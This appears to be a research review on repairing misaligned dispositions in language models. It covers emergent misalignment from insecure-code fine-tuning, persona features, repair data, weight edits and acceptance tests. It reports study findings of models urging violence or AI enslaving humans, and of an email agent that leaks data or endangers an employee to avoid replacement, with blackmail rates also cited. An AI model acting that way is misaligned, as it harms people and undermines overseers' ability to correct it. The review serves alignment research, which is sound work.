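Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different kinds of damage. Blur removes details that a network needs to build its basic features, and everything it learns later depends on those features. Text about deceptive AI leaves a model's grammar and most of its knowledge correct, so it resembles the swapped class names more than the blur. The image networks recovered from swapped names at any stage.

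The harmful data were also much more concentrated in the vision experiments. Every image was blurred for dozens of epochs, whereas Tice and colleagues' main models were trained on about 99 tokens of ordinary text for every token about misaligned AI. Ordinary text keeps exercising most of the features a model needs for good behaviour. A language model whose first 100 billion tokens were all corrupted might well suffer lasting harm to its abilities.

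The later data also differs in how much new information it contains. The image networks trained on the same photographs 160 times, while a language model mostly reads new text. In the linear networks, early training did lasting harm only when the later task supplied few observations. Spare capacity may also help a network recover, since the wide image networks recovered from random labels.

Results for language models also differ depending on what researchers measured. Shinnick and colleagues found that early training mattered most for a skill that ordinary text doesn't teach directly. Constantinescu and colleagues found no penalty for starting late when they measured English, which the later data taught directly. Most language models can already behave well or badly, and fairly little training can change which they do, so one would expect recent text to strongly influence dispositions, even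 if the abilities behind them formed early.

### What the experiments haven't varied

None of these experiments varied when harmful text appeared in pretraining while keeping its amount and concentration fixed. Tice and colleagues used harmful text but changed its amount and concentration along with the timing. Lu and colleagues kept the amount fixed and reversed the order, but their text was protective, and both positions were close to the end of pretraining. Their DPO also wasn't meant to improve safety, so the experiment measured how well refusal survived rather than how well a repair worked.

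Another difficulty is that the learning rate usually falls during pretraining, so the same document changes the weights less if it comes late, unless the developer raises the rate again for midtraining, as Tice and colleagues did. Shinnick and colleagues avoided this problem by pausing language pretraining, training on the abstract task with a separate optimiser, and then resuming where they had left off.

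Their method would also work for harmful documents. Researchers could insert the same documents at the start, middle or end of pretraining, and train a control on neutral documents at the same point. They would then post-train every model to correct the damaged behaviour and measure the gap from the control before and after. A relearning test would show whether early damage that seemed to have faded had left a trace. Early damage might be smaller than late damage, but post-training might also remove a smaller share of it. The entrenchment account would then be right that early damage is harder to undo, although late damage would still leave the worse model.

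## Does a model that resists repair also resist other training?

Of the three explanations, only lost plasticity implies that a damaged model should be slow to learn anything new, not just safe behaviour. So if a damaged model resists repair but learns everything else as fast as its matched control, it probably hasn't lost plasticity. Lu and colleagues' branches fit this pattern, since they learned arithmetic equally well but lost different amounts of refusal.

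The argument has three premises, none of them fully established: lost plasticity slows every kind of learning, damaged models learn other things at normal speed, and changing a disposition is the kind of learning that lost plasticity would slow.

Lost plasticity may slow learning on some tasks more than others. The models that Ren and colleagues trained on medical text became slower at learning mathematics and programming, but not at learning more medical text, so testing a model on a single unrelated task could miss a slowdown. Resistance can also depend on the training method. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used six fine-tuning methods to make four chat models behave worse. Gemma 2 resisted five of the methods but not the sixth, so a researcher who had tried only one or two might have concluded that the model was hard to change by any method.

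There is little direct evidence on how fast damaged models learn other things. There is much more evidence on how easily dispositions change, but most of it comes from models that researchers made worse by fine-tuning.

### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

The best-known case is emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. But it also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. For example, it recommended violence or said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The rate was about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models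 hardly showed the effect.

The insecure code alone doesn't explain the result. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class, the same answers didn't produce similar misbehaviour. Training on secure code didn't either. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the assistant's apparent intent in the examples as well as the content of its answers.

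A few thousand examples can therefore change a broad disposition in a model that has finished all its training. The effect doesn't depend on post-training. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on the insecure code. It answered every question with code, so they had to place the questions inside a web-application template. It then gave misaligned answers at a high rate, and more often than the chat version of the same model did in that template.

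### Features that act like characters

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, from OpenAI, looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. They trained it on the model's activations on pretraining text, since they expected the important features to form in pretraining. The search had three steps:

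1. They measured how strongly each of 2.1 million features responded to 44 test prompts, before and after fine-tuning on bad answers, and kept the 1,000 that had increased most.
2. They steered the original model with each feature by changing its activations from **x** to **x** + *s***d**, where **d** is the feature's direction and *s* is a strength, limited so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.
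3. They kept the ten features that caused the most misbehaviour, and checked that a negative *s* reduced it in the misaligned models.

The strongest of the ten features, which the researchers call the toxic persona feature, responds mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. Several others respond to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining. When fine-tuning rewards bad advice, making one of these characters more active lowers the loss quickly, but it also brings out the character's other habits.

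Later work supports this account in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered single features in four open-weight models. Steering raised misalignment to as much as 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned ones back nearly to their original rates. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a second group of features, which become less active in misaligned models. Strengthening them restores good behaviour, but weakening many of them in an aligned model does little harm. Misalignment may therefore involve both a more active bad character and a less active helpful one.

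These findings complicate the premise that lost plasticity would make dispositions hard to change. If fine-tuning only makes existing features more or less active, a network that had become bad at building new features might still change its dispositions easily. Quick changes of disposition are therefore weak evidence that a network's plasticity is intact. But lost plasticity would also be a less likely cause of failed repair, because a repair that only adjusts existing features would require little new learning.

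### Reversal with about 140 examples

The OpenAI team then repaired the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Training on secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1% in 35 updates of four examples each, or about 140 examples. The paper puts the total at 120 in one place and 200 in another. The remaining 0.1% came from a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the score to 0.5% in the same number of updates.

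These scores come from answers to the same 44 prompts, graded by a version of GPT-4o. An answer counted as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Wanting more power didn't count by itself. On a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour became less common, but some kinds hadn't returned to their original level after 180 updates. The model repaired with health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The researchers suggest that training on an unrelated subject mostly suppresses the spread of the bad behaviour, while training on the original subject does more to reverse what the model learned.

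A low score can also hide a change inside the model. When only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, the misalignment score was still zero, but the toxic persona feature had already become more active. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately in models' outputs and found that a low overall rate could hide large changes in some of them. Dubiński and colleagues' coding cues brought back some misbehaviour even after 10,000 good examples, so a score near zero may not mean complete repair.

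### The same network, with different repair data

If a repair fails, training the same weights on other data is one way to test whether the network is the cause. Epifano (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in *Correct, Don't Delete*. Epifano made the model misaligned by training it on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice and an equal number of ordinary chats. The model then answered 56 general questions 20 times each, and 28.5% of its coherent answers were misaligned. Epifano next trained copies of this model for 107 more updates, each on one of three sets of 1,712 examples with answers of similar total length, and repeated everything with three random seeds.

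| Further training | Misaligned answers | Quality of medical advice (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | about 22 |
| Ordinary chat | 14.9% | about 60 |
| Correct answers to new medical questions | 2.5% | about 73 |
| Correct answers to the questions that had bad ones | 2.4% | 75 |

After training on ordinary chat, the model still misbehaved about half as often as before. With the same number of updates on different data, the same weights reached 2.4%, so most of the remaining misbehaviour came from the choice of data. Testing only ordinary chat could have made the network seem hard to change. The correct answers didn't have to cover the same questions as the bad ones, as long as they were about medicine. None of the repairs fully restored the quality of the model's medical advice, which had scored 85.5 before the bad training.

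Most of Epifano's work concerns what to do with bad examples before a model trains on them. Deleting a quarter of them left the misalignment rate at 26.8%, but replacing the same examples with correct answers lowered it to 19.5%. The rate was 26.3% when half were deleted and 14.1% when half were replaced. Rewording the bad advice without correcting it had no clear benefit, which suggests that the content of the new answers lowered the rate.

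Epifano didn't test whether the repaired models misbehave in response to cues or whether the repair survives more training. The damage was also unusually easy to separate from the rest of the network, because Epifano froze the original weights and trained only a rank-1 adapter, a small addition that can change one of the model's weight matrices in a single direction. Removing the adapter would have restored the original model exactly.

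### Failures that nobody added

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work as alignment researchers on faults that models already had. The agents tried to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and power-seeking, in open models with two to seven billion parameters. They had up to 48 hours to search the literature, propose methods and test them. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor and couldn't use answers copied from a stronger model.

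The team scored each method by the share of the possible improvement it achieved on each benchmark,

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score),

and combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any one of them fails to improve. If a model's honesty score rose from 0.40 to 0.91, for example, the method would have closed 85% of the gap. Anthropic reports that the agents did close 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the best idea from experienced human researchers, who couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

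For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But in two comparisons on sycophancy, the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. Larger training sets didn't produce better scores. About three-quarters of the methods used answers written by the model being repaired, so the model could often already produce the better behaviour.

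Chen and colleagues also tried this on a much stronger model, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that had gone through some initial supervised training but not most of Anthropic's alignment training. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, brought the checkpoint to 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The agent had used the same kind of audit to choose its data, so the comparison probably makes its result look better than it is. The team didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

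### Was the damage too light to tell us much?

In most of these studies, the models acquired bad dispositions late in training and from little data. Undoing the effects of a few thousand examples may be weak evidence about whether training can undo a disposition learned over trillions of tokens. A model damaged late also has an earlier good state to return to. Askin and colleagues suggested that earlier safety training might be why their misaligned models recovered so easily. Deeb and Roger found that facts learned in fine-tuning were much easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining.

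*An Emergent Mirage* provides some further support. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The gradients were smaller during the safe phase, as one would expect if the model needed less change to return to good behaviour than to leave it. But gradients also depend on how predictable the text is, so this is weak evidence.

One reply, which answers part of the objection, is that although fine-tuning may add the misbehaviour late, the features behind it come from pretraining. A small number of good examples can therefore make a feature learned from a huge corpus less active. This shows that post-training can suppress such features, but not that suppressing them is equally easy when the model has used them by default since pretraining.

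Safety training may also matter less than the objection assumes. When the OpenAI team fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. This result and the base-model result from Betley and colleagues show that a model's disposition can change quickly without earlier safety training. But both experiments made models worse, and neither shows that a model without a good state to return to would recover as fast.

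Chen and colleagues' results address the objection more directly, because the models had these failures after ordinary pretraining and post-training, without anyone adding them by light fine-tuning. But without matched models as controls, it's unclear where the failures came from. Sycophancy, for instance, might come from post-training that rewarded agreement. It's also unclear whether any of the failures counts as damage, or how much better a model with cleaner pretraining would have done.

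Baines and colleagues' charter models are another reply to the objection, because a few fine-tuning examples outweighed a disposition the models had learned in midtraining. Midtraining is far shorter than pretraining, though. Together, the replies make it unlikely that dispositions are generally hard to change. The objection still holds for the narrower question of whether damage from pretraining is harder to repair than equally bad behaviour from fine-tuning.

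### Two apparent cases of a model becoming stiff

Zhang, Li and colleagues come closest to showing general resistance to training. They alternated harmful training and safety training on Llama 3.1 8B for five rounds. In later rounds, harmful training left the model less unsafe than it had in earlier rounds, and safety training left it less safe. Behaviour therefore changed less in both directions, as expected if the model had lost plasticity. The model's general abilities also declined modestly.

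Another explanation is that each round left traces of its own training, so the model ended up with a mixture of the two behaviours. Lost plasticity would also have slowed the learning of an unrelated task, but the experiment didn't include one. The result is still a reason not to assume that a model can be repaired any number of times without harm.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, a model trained on safe financial advice also seemed to resist becoming misaligned again, but this resistance disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths of the safe and risky answers.

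### An experiment that would decide

A better experiment would compare repair with other learning in the same models. It would start with two models pretrained on the same text, except that harmful documents in one corpus are replaced with neutral ones in the other. After identical post-training, the researchers would check that the model trained on the harmful documents still misbehaves more, since otherwise there is no lasting damage to study.

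Researchers would then fine-tune a copy of the clean model until it misbehaves as often as the model damaged in pretraining. This third model's damage is late and light, so comparing the repair of the two damaged models tests the objection directly. The third model also shows how long a repair of the same size should take, which the clean control can't do because it has less misbehaviour to remove.

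Copies of all three models would go through the following training:

- **Unrelated tasks.** One could be a language absent from pretraining, and another a harmless new habit, such as ending every answer with a question. The habit matters because a model might learn languages normally but be slow to change how it behaves. The researchers would compare both learning speed and performance on new examples once the models fit the training data equally well.
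- **Repair.** Each model would get 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 good examples that cover the situations where the damage appears. Another run would repeat the smallest set for as many updates as the largest one needs.
- **Reset, then either of the above.** The researchers would shrink the weights and add noise, or reinitialise the last layers, and then train briefly on ordinary text to restore general abilities. All three models need the same treatment, since a reset changes any network.

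The explanations predict different results for the model damaged in pretraining:

| | Lost plasticity | Entrenched representation | Inadequate repair data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated tasks | Slower than in the other two models | As fast as in the other two | As fast as in the other two |
| Repair | Slower than after late damage at every amount of data | Good behaviour on standard tests, but more misbehaviour behind cues or faster relearning than after late damage | Improves with more or better-chosen data, about as fast as after late damage |
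| Effect of a reset | Speeds up unrelated tasks and repair | Helps repair only if it disrupts the old feature, with no special benefit for unrelated tasks | No more benefit than in the other two |

The reset experiment also needs to include the unrelated tasks, because a reset that makes repair succeed may have either restored the network's ability to learn or destroyed the bad feature. Lee, Foote and colleagues used a similar mixture of shrinking and noise specifically to remove old knowledge. Successful repair would point to lost plasticity only if the reset also produced a distinct improvement on the unrelated tasks.

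The sizes of the effects matter as much as their direction. Suppose the clean model learns the unrelated tasks in 200 updates and the damaged one needs 220, a slowdown of 10%. If repair takes 300 updates after late damage but 900 after damage from pretraining, a general slowdown of 10% would account for only about 30 of the extra 600. The damaged model would have lost some plasticity, but that wouldn't be the main reason repair was slow.

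Earlier experiments cover parts of this design. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured unrelated learning, Xing and colleagues varied the amount of repair data, Askin and colleagues varied the misaligned share of the pretraining data, and Nikishin and colleagues tested resets. None of these experiments compared repair with unrelated learning in models that differed only in harmful pretraining text.

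The two pretraining runs would be the main expense, but a first attempt could instead use the models that Tice and colleagues released. The most useful pair is the unfiltered model and the filtered one, because the unfiltered model still misbehaved more after post-training. With only one run of each, a small difference in learning speed could be due to chance. But if the unfiltered model resisted well-targeted repair and still learned a new language and a new habit as fast as the filtered one, lost plasticity would be an unlikely explanation for the resistance.

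## What a developer can do about a damaged model

A developer who finds lasting damage has options ranging from adding a few thousand training examples to repeating pretraining. The remedies that need less computing are worth trying first, because their success or failure also helps show which explanation is true. The table lists the options roughly in order of the computing they need, although an edit to the weights can need less than either remedy above it.

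| Remedy | Main cost | When it should work |
|---|---|---|
| More or better-aimed repair data | Writing the data and a short training run | The earlier repair data were too few or missed the damaged behaviour |
| Continued pretraining on corrective documents | Up to about a billion tokens, then new post-training | Examples can't cover every situation where the damage appears |
| Edits to the weights | Minutes to hours of computing | The damage is a side effect of a known training stage, or the network has lost plasticity |
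| Distillation into a fresh network | A large share of the cost of pretraining | An old feature survives other repairs |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | Every stage after that checkpoint | Any explanation, if the damage came later |
| Pretraining again | The whole training run | Any explanation, if the developer knows what to change |

*EngGPT2* (2026) reports that training the model of the same name took about 235,000 GPU hours for pretraining, 12,000 for midtraining and 4,000 for post-training. At €2 an hour, repeating the post-training would cost €8,000, and repeating everything would cost about €500,000. Post-training can cost much more. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of their 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model at $2.75 million, and the nine days of post-training account for about $440,000 of that. They ran each stage several times with different settings and used much of the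 computing for tests.

### Better repair data

The quality of the examples can matter more than their number. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on three million tokens of advice about ethical dilemmas. Claude wrote the answers itself, then rewrote each one while referring to the relevant part of Anthropic's principles. The trained model misbehaved in about 1% of tests, compared with 19% when the rewriting step was left out.

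Training data can teach a model a bad habit if too many examples share a pattern. In Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, researchers tried to teach Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each example was reasonable, but so many contained a clarifying question that the model began asking for clarification even when asked "What is 1+1?". The team now has a language model look for recurring patterns in each dataset and count them before training.

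The team also mixed its examples with ordinary fine-tuning data. Without this, the model sometimes got worse at using tools, and a model that can't use a tool may appear to be refusing to misuse it. With the mixture, the chat examples improved behaviour to some degree on all four safety tests, including two that involved agent tasks absent from the examples.

Reinforcement learning can also spread good behaviour beyond its training examples. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's usual reinforcement-learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction. A second model got the same amount of training on the usual data alone. The first model scored higher on 44 of 53 independent tests and significantly lower on three. Its average across all 53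 was 9.1 percentage points higher. When the new conversations were all about health, the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on code.

### Explaining the behaviour before demonstrating it

A set of training examples can fit several motives, and a model trained on them may learn the wrong one. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether documents that explain the intended behaviour could determine which motive a model learns. They trained two copies of a pretrained Llama 3.1 8B model on different documents. One set attributed a list of cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other attributed them to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats, which expressed those preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the copy trained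 on the affordability documents preferred cheaper options in art and transport, and the other copy took more pro-American positions on politics.

The team then tried the method on a more serious problem. In the test, a model works as a company's email agent, discovers that the company may replace it, and can leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this. The documents explained why fear of replacement is a poor reason to act and why good ends don't justify harmful means. The fine-tuning examples were simple conversations without tools.

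| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, harmful actions | Qwen3-32B, harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Before the team's training | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

With the documents, which totalled 41 million tokens, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many examples to reach a given level of behaviour. But for Qwen3, a large enough set of examples with written reasoning did as well as the documents and examples together, and both approaches brought misbehaviour close to zero. The documents may therefore fill a gap in the repair data more efficiently, rather than achieve something that examples can't. They also dealt directly with self-preservation, which the test measured.

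Explaining the rules helped more than just listing them. Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its safety rules to justify a harmful act in 20% of cases after training on a document that only listed the rules, 12% when the rules were more detailed and 2% when the document gave reasons for each rule.

Baines and colleagues give reasons for caution besides the effect of a few conflicting examples. Their documents about the charter included stories of clerks applying each clause. When they replaced the stories about the two clauses missing from fine-tuning with general descriptions, the models followed those clauses less often. In a second experiment, they taught models the rules of an invented programming language through documents, then demonstrated only half of the rules. As fine-tuning went on, models of every size tested followed the other half less and less. A developer should therefore remove conflicting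 examples from post-training first, and shouldn't expect a description to replace a demonstration.

Training on the documents takes little compute. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 H100 hours for each full run of 550 billion tokens. If compute is proportional to tokens, their late stage of one billion tokens took about 36 H100 hours, and the fine-tuning that followed, at about four billion tokens, took four times as many. The late documents lowered the average score on seven ability tests from 49% to 47%, and the score on a test of general knowledge from 53% to 47%. Training on documents about aligned AI also failed to protect models from emergent misalignment, so it can't replace checks on later fine-tuning data.

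Most of these methods start from a pretrained model, which means repeating post-training. Google DeepMind's team spent weeks on document training that damaged Gemini's abilities, and suspects that starting from a pretrained checkpoint instead of a finished assistant helped. Baines and colleagues used a shortcut that they call grafting. They trained the base model on the documents, then added the resulting change in its weights to the finished assistant:

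θ_new = θ_assistant + (θ_after documents − θ_base).

This avoids repeating post-training, but the charter documents influenced the grafted model less than they had influenced other models.

### Removing accidental damage from the weights

Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, restore abilities that fine-tuning has damaged without training the model again. Their method handles one weight matrix at a time:

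1. Subtract the matrix before fine-tuning from the matrix after it, which gives the change Δ.
2. Split Δ into its singular components, each of which is a simple pattern of change with a strength *s*.
3. Multiply the median strength by 2.858 to get a threshold (the factor differs for matrices that aren't square).
4. Discard every component at or below the threshold, and add the rest back to the matrix from before fine-tuning.

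If the median strength is 0.1, the threshold is 0.286, so the method keeps a component of strength 2 and removes one of strength 0.2. The method assumes that what fine-tuning taught the model lies in a few strong components. The many weak components are mostly noise from training on small batches, and this noise can disturb other abilities.

Abro and Tahir fine-tuned two models, with three and four billion parameters, separately on seven tasks, then tested them on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least three points and 55 rose by at least three. On average, the method recovered 81% of the losses, kept 73% of the gains and preserved 97% of performance on the fine-tuned task. Averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning recovered 76% of the losses but kept only 56% of the gains.

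In the worst case, fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on medical questions lowered its score on school mathematics from 93.0% to 1.1%, and the method recovered 88% of the drop. Fine-tuning a Llama model on a common-sense reasoning task lowered its refusal rate for harmful requests from 88.0% to 75.5%, and the method raised it to 84.0% without any safety data.

The method needs an undamaged earlier model because everything it discards returns to that model's values. Suppose pretraining has already added a harmful change *H* to the weights, so that the earlier matrix is *W* + *H*. The repaired matrix is then

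*W* + *H* + Δ*,

where Δ* is the part of the later change that survives the threshold. *H* stays in place whatever the threshold. The method could even undo part of a previous repair, if that repair consisted of many weak changes.

A clean checkpoint from just before a harmful midtraining stage would meet this requirement, but the method might still keep the damage. A disposition learned directly from the harmful text would have lowered the training loss, so it probably belongs to the strong components. The method is better suited to accidental damage, such as safety lost during harmless fine-tuning. It takes minutes on one GPU for small models, and Abro and Tahir estimate that it would take hours for a trillion-parameter model.

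The obvious edit for lost plasticity is shrink and perturb, followed by enough training to restore the model's abilities. No one has tested it as a way to repair a language model's disposition.

### Going back, or starting again

If a feature that survives an edit or more fine-tuning keeps bringing the behaviour back, distilling the model into a fresh network can remove that feature. But distillation can take more than half as much compute as retraining, so going back to an earlier checkpoint may well take less.

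The compute saved by retraining from a checkpoint instead of from scratch depends on when the damage occurred. For a three-billion-parameter model, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports 6,300 GPU hours for a full run and 1,900, or 30% as much, for a different final stage started from a saved checkpoint. Some of the 1,900 hours was spent on padding that denser packing of the text would remove. Going back to the end of Olmo 3's main pretraining would mean repeating about 2.5 days of midtraining and long-context training and nine days of post-training. The stages between main pretraining and post-training can be much longer in other models. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* counts 3.2 trillion tokens in these stages for SmolLM3, compared with 150 billion for the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

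To find a clean checkpoint, a developer could test one from the middle of training, then one from the middle of the half where the damage must have started, and so on. Five tests would be enough for 32 checkpoints. But this search works only if damage persists once it appears, and misalignment in one of Tice and colleagues' models dropped sharply during midtraining for no clear reason. The developer would also need to briefly post-train each checkpoint before testing it, since a base model's behaviour is a poor guide to the finished model's.

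A developer who pretrains again can change anything, but just deleting the harmful text may not help. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of a web corpus. Their full safety treatment included rewritten harmful text, refusals and warning tags, which Sam and colleagues also used, and articles explaining why harmful requests are wrong. All the models then got similar instruction tuning that included safety data.

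Before instruction tuning, harmful prompts succeeded 44% of the time with the ordinary model and 11% with the one that had the full safety treatment. After it, both rates were low and the models looked alike. The team then fine-tuned them on school mathematics, and a large difference appeared:

| Pretraining text | Harmful prompts that succeeded after mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
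| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| With rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| With refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With moral explanations as well | 20.0% |
| Full treatment, including warning tags | 8.4% |

The model trained only on the safest text (second row) is the closest thing to a matched control, and it did slightly worse than the model trained on ordinary text. The ordinary model's problem therefore seems to have been a lack of protective text more than the presence of harmful text. This makes it hard to accept Maini and colleagues' conclusion, that post-training doesn't remove unsafe behaviour learned in pretraining, as an account of damage.

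The team also tried adding the warning tags only in instruction tuning. After the mathematics fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful prompts succeeded, compared with about 8% when the tags were in pretraining. Tagging in pretraining involved far more text, so the difference could be due to the timing, the amount of tagged text, or both. A developer who has decided to pretrain a new model should still add text that explains good behaviour as well as filter out bad text. Stronger weight decay might also make the new base model easier to fine-tune.

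### Deciding whether the repair worked

A developer can use the four tests of repair as acceptance checks. The numbers in this table are invented to show how a developer would use a matched control.

| Test | Result in the matched control | Accept the repaired model if |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: the usual safety questions | Misbehaves in 1% of answers | Its rate is also about 1%, and it refuses no more harmless requests than the control |
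| Transfer: long conversations and agent tasks unlike the repair data | Misbehaves in 4% of trials | Its rate is also about 4%, even though this is higher than in chat |
| Cue: questions that resemble the harmful training data | Misbehaves in 1% of answers, with or without the cue | The cue makes no more difference than it does in the control |
| Relearning: brief training on the old behaviour | Learns it in 200 updates | It needs about 200 updates too |

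A developer should decide in advance how much worse than the control the repaired model can be, and collect enough answers to detect a gap of that size. With 100 answers from each model, the developer might not detect the difference between a repaired model that misbehaves in 3% of answers and a control that misbehaves in 1%. With 10,000 independent answers from each and rates near 1%, the uncertainty shrinks to about 0.2 percentage points.

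For the standard test, the developer could use the evaluations in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which measure how well models follow OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. The standard test should also include ability tests, and the developer should compare the scores on each one separately, since an average could hide a collapse like the one Abro and Tahir saw in mathematics.

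The transfer test has to use situations the developer kept out of the repair data, or it could miss faults like the ones that remained in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google DeepMind had a second model try to provoke bad behaviour over five turns, changing its approach after each reply. This can expose faults that no single question would, such as giving up a correct opinion when the user objects.

Before the relearning test, it makes sense to fine-tune both models on harmless data, as Maini and colleagues did, because customers are more likely to do this than to teach a model to misbehave. Jagadeesh and colleagues ran a harsher test by training models on inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. The model that had been trained on the beneficial-trait data lost less of its good behaviour than the comparison model, but they haven't established why.

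A developer can also compare the models' activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that simple tools could reveal the subject of a model's narrow fine-tuning. A trace of the harmful subject that the control lacks would be a reason to search for more cues. But a narrow repair dataset could also leave traces, so the control needs the same repair data here too.

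If a developer has no matched control, the best substitute is a checkpoint from before the damage, put through the same post-training. If there is no such checkpoint, the developer can train two smaller models, one with the harmful text and one without, and try the repair on those, though the large model may respond differently.

### What leading developers have published

Anthropic has described its practice in the most detail. Kutasov and colleagues write that the company trains Claude first on synthetic documents about its principles, then on carefully written answers to difficult questions, and finally in varied reinforcement-learning environments. In their experiments, training on documents and stories about well-behaved AI lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. They report applying their techniques to every production model from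 Claude Opus 4.5 onwards.

They also report that the training is incomplete. Even Opus 4.5 answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what it believes itself. The principles come from Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which covers the company's general-access models. Anthropic notes that some specialised models don't fully fit the document. In July 2026, Anthropic also published research on confining knowledge with dangerous uses to separate modules during pretraining, so that a developer can switch them off. That research doesn't address how a model tends to behave.

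OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the company's rules for model behaviour as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. OpenAI has also published a test in which researchers added documents about aligned AI during midtraining and found no meaningful improvement on realistic tasks. They chose midtraining because OpenAI could test a change there with less risk than a change to pretraining, and so would be more likely to adopt it. They remain interested in other kinds of document. Google DeepMind's work on Gemini 3 Flash is an informal research update, and the team doesn't report using the method in a released model.

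In these publications, none of the three companies gives the full mixture of text that shaped a released model's behaviour before post-training, reports what that part of the training cost, or compares the model with a version that skipped it. Anthropic improved its training data, environments and rewards over the same period, so outsiders can't tell how much of Claude's improvement came from the documents. Baines and colleagues expect that the leading companies have better methods than the public ones they tested, and ask for more open testing of them.
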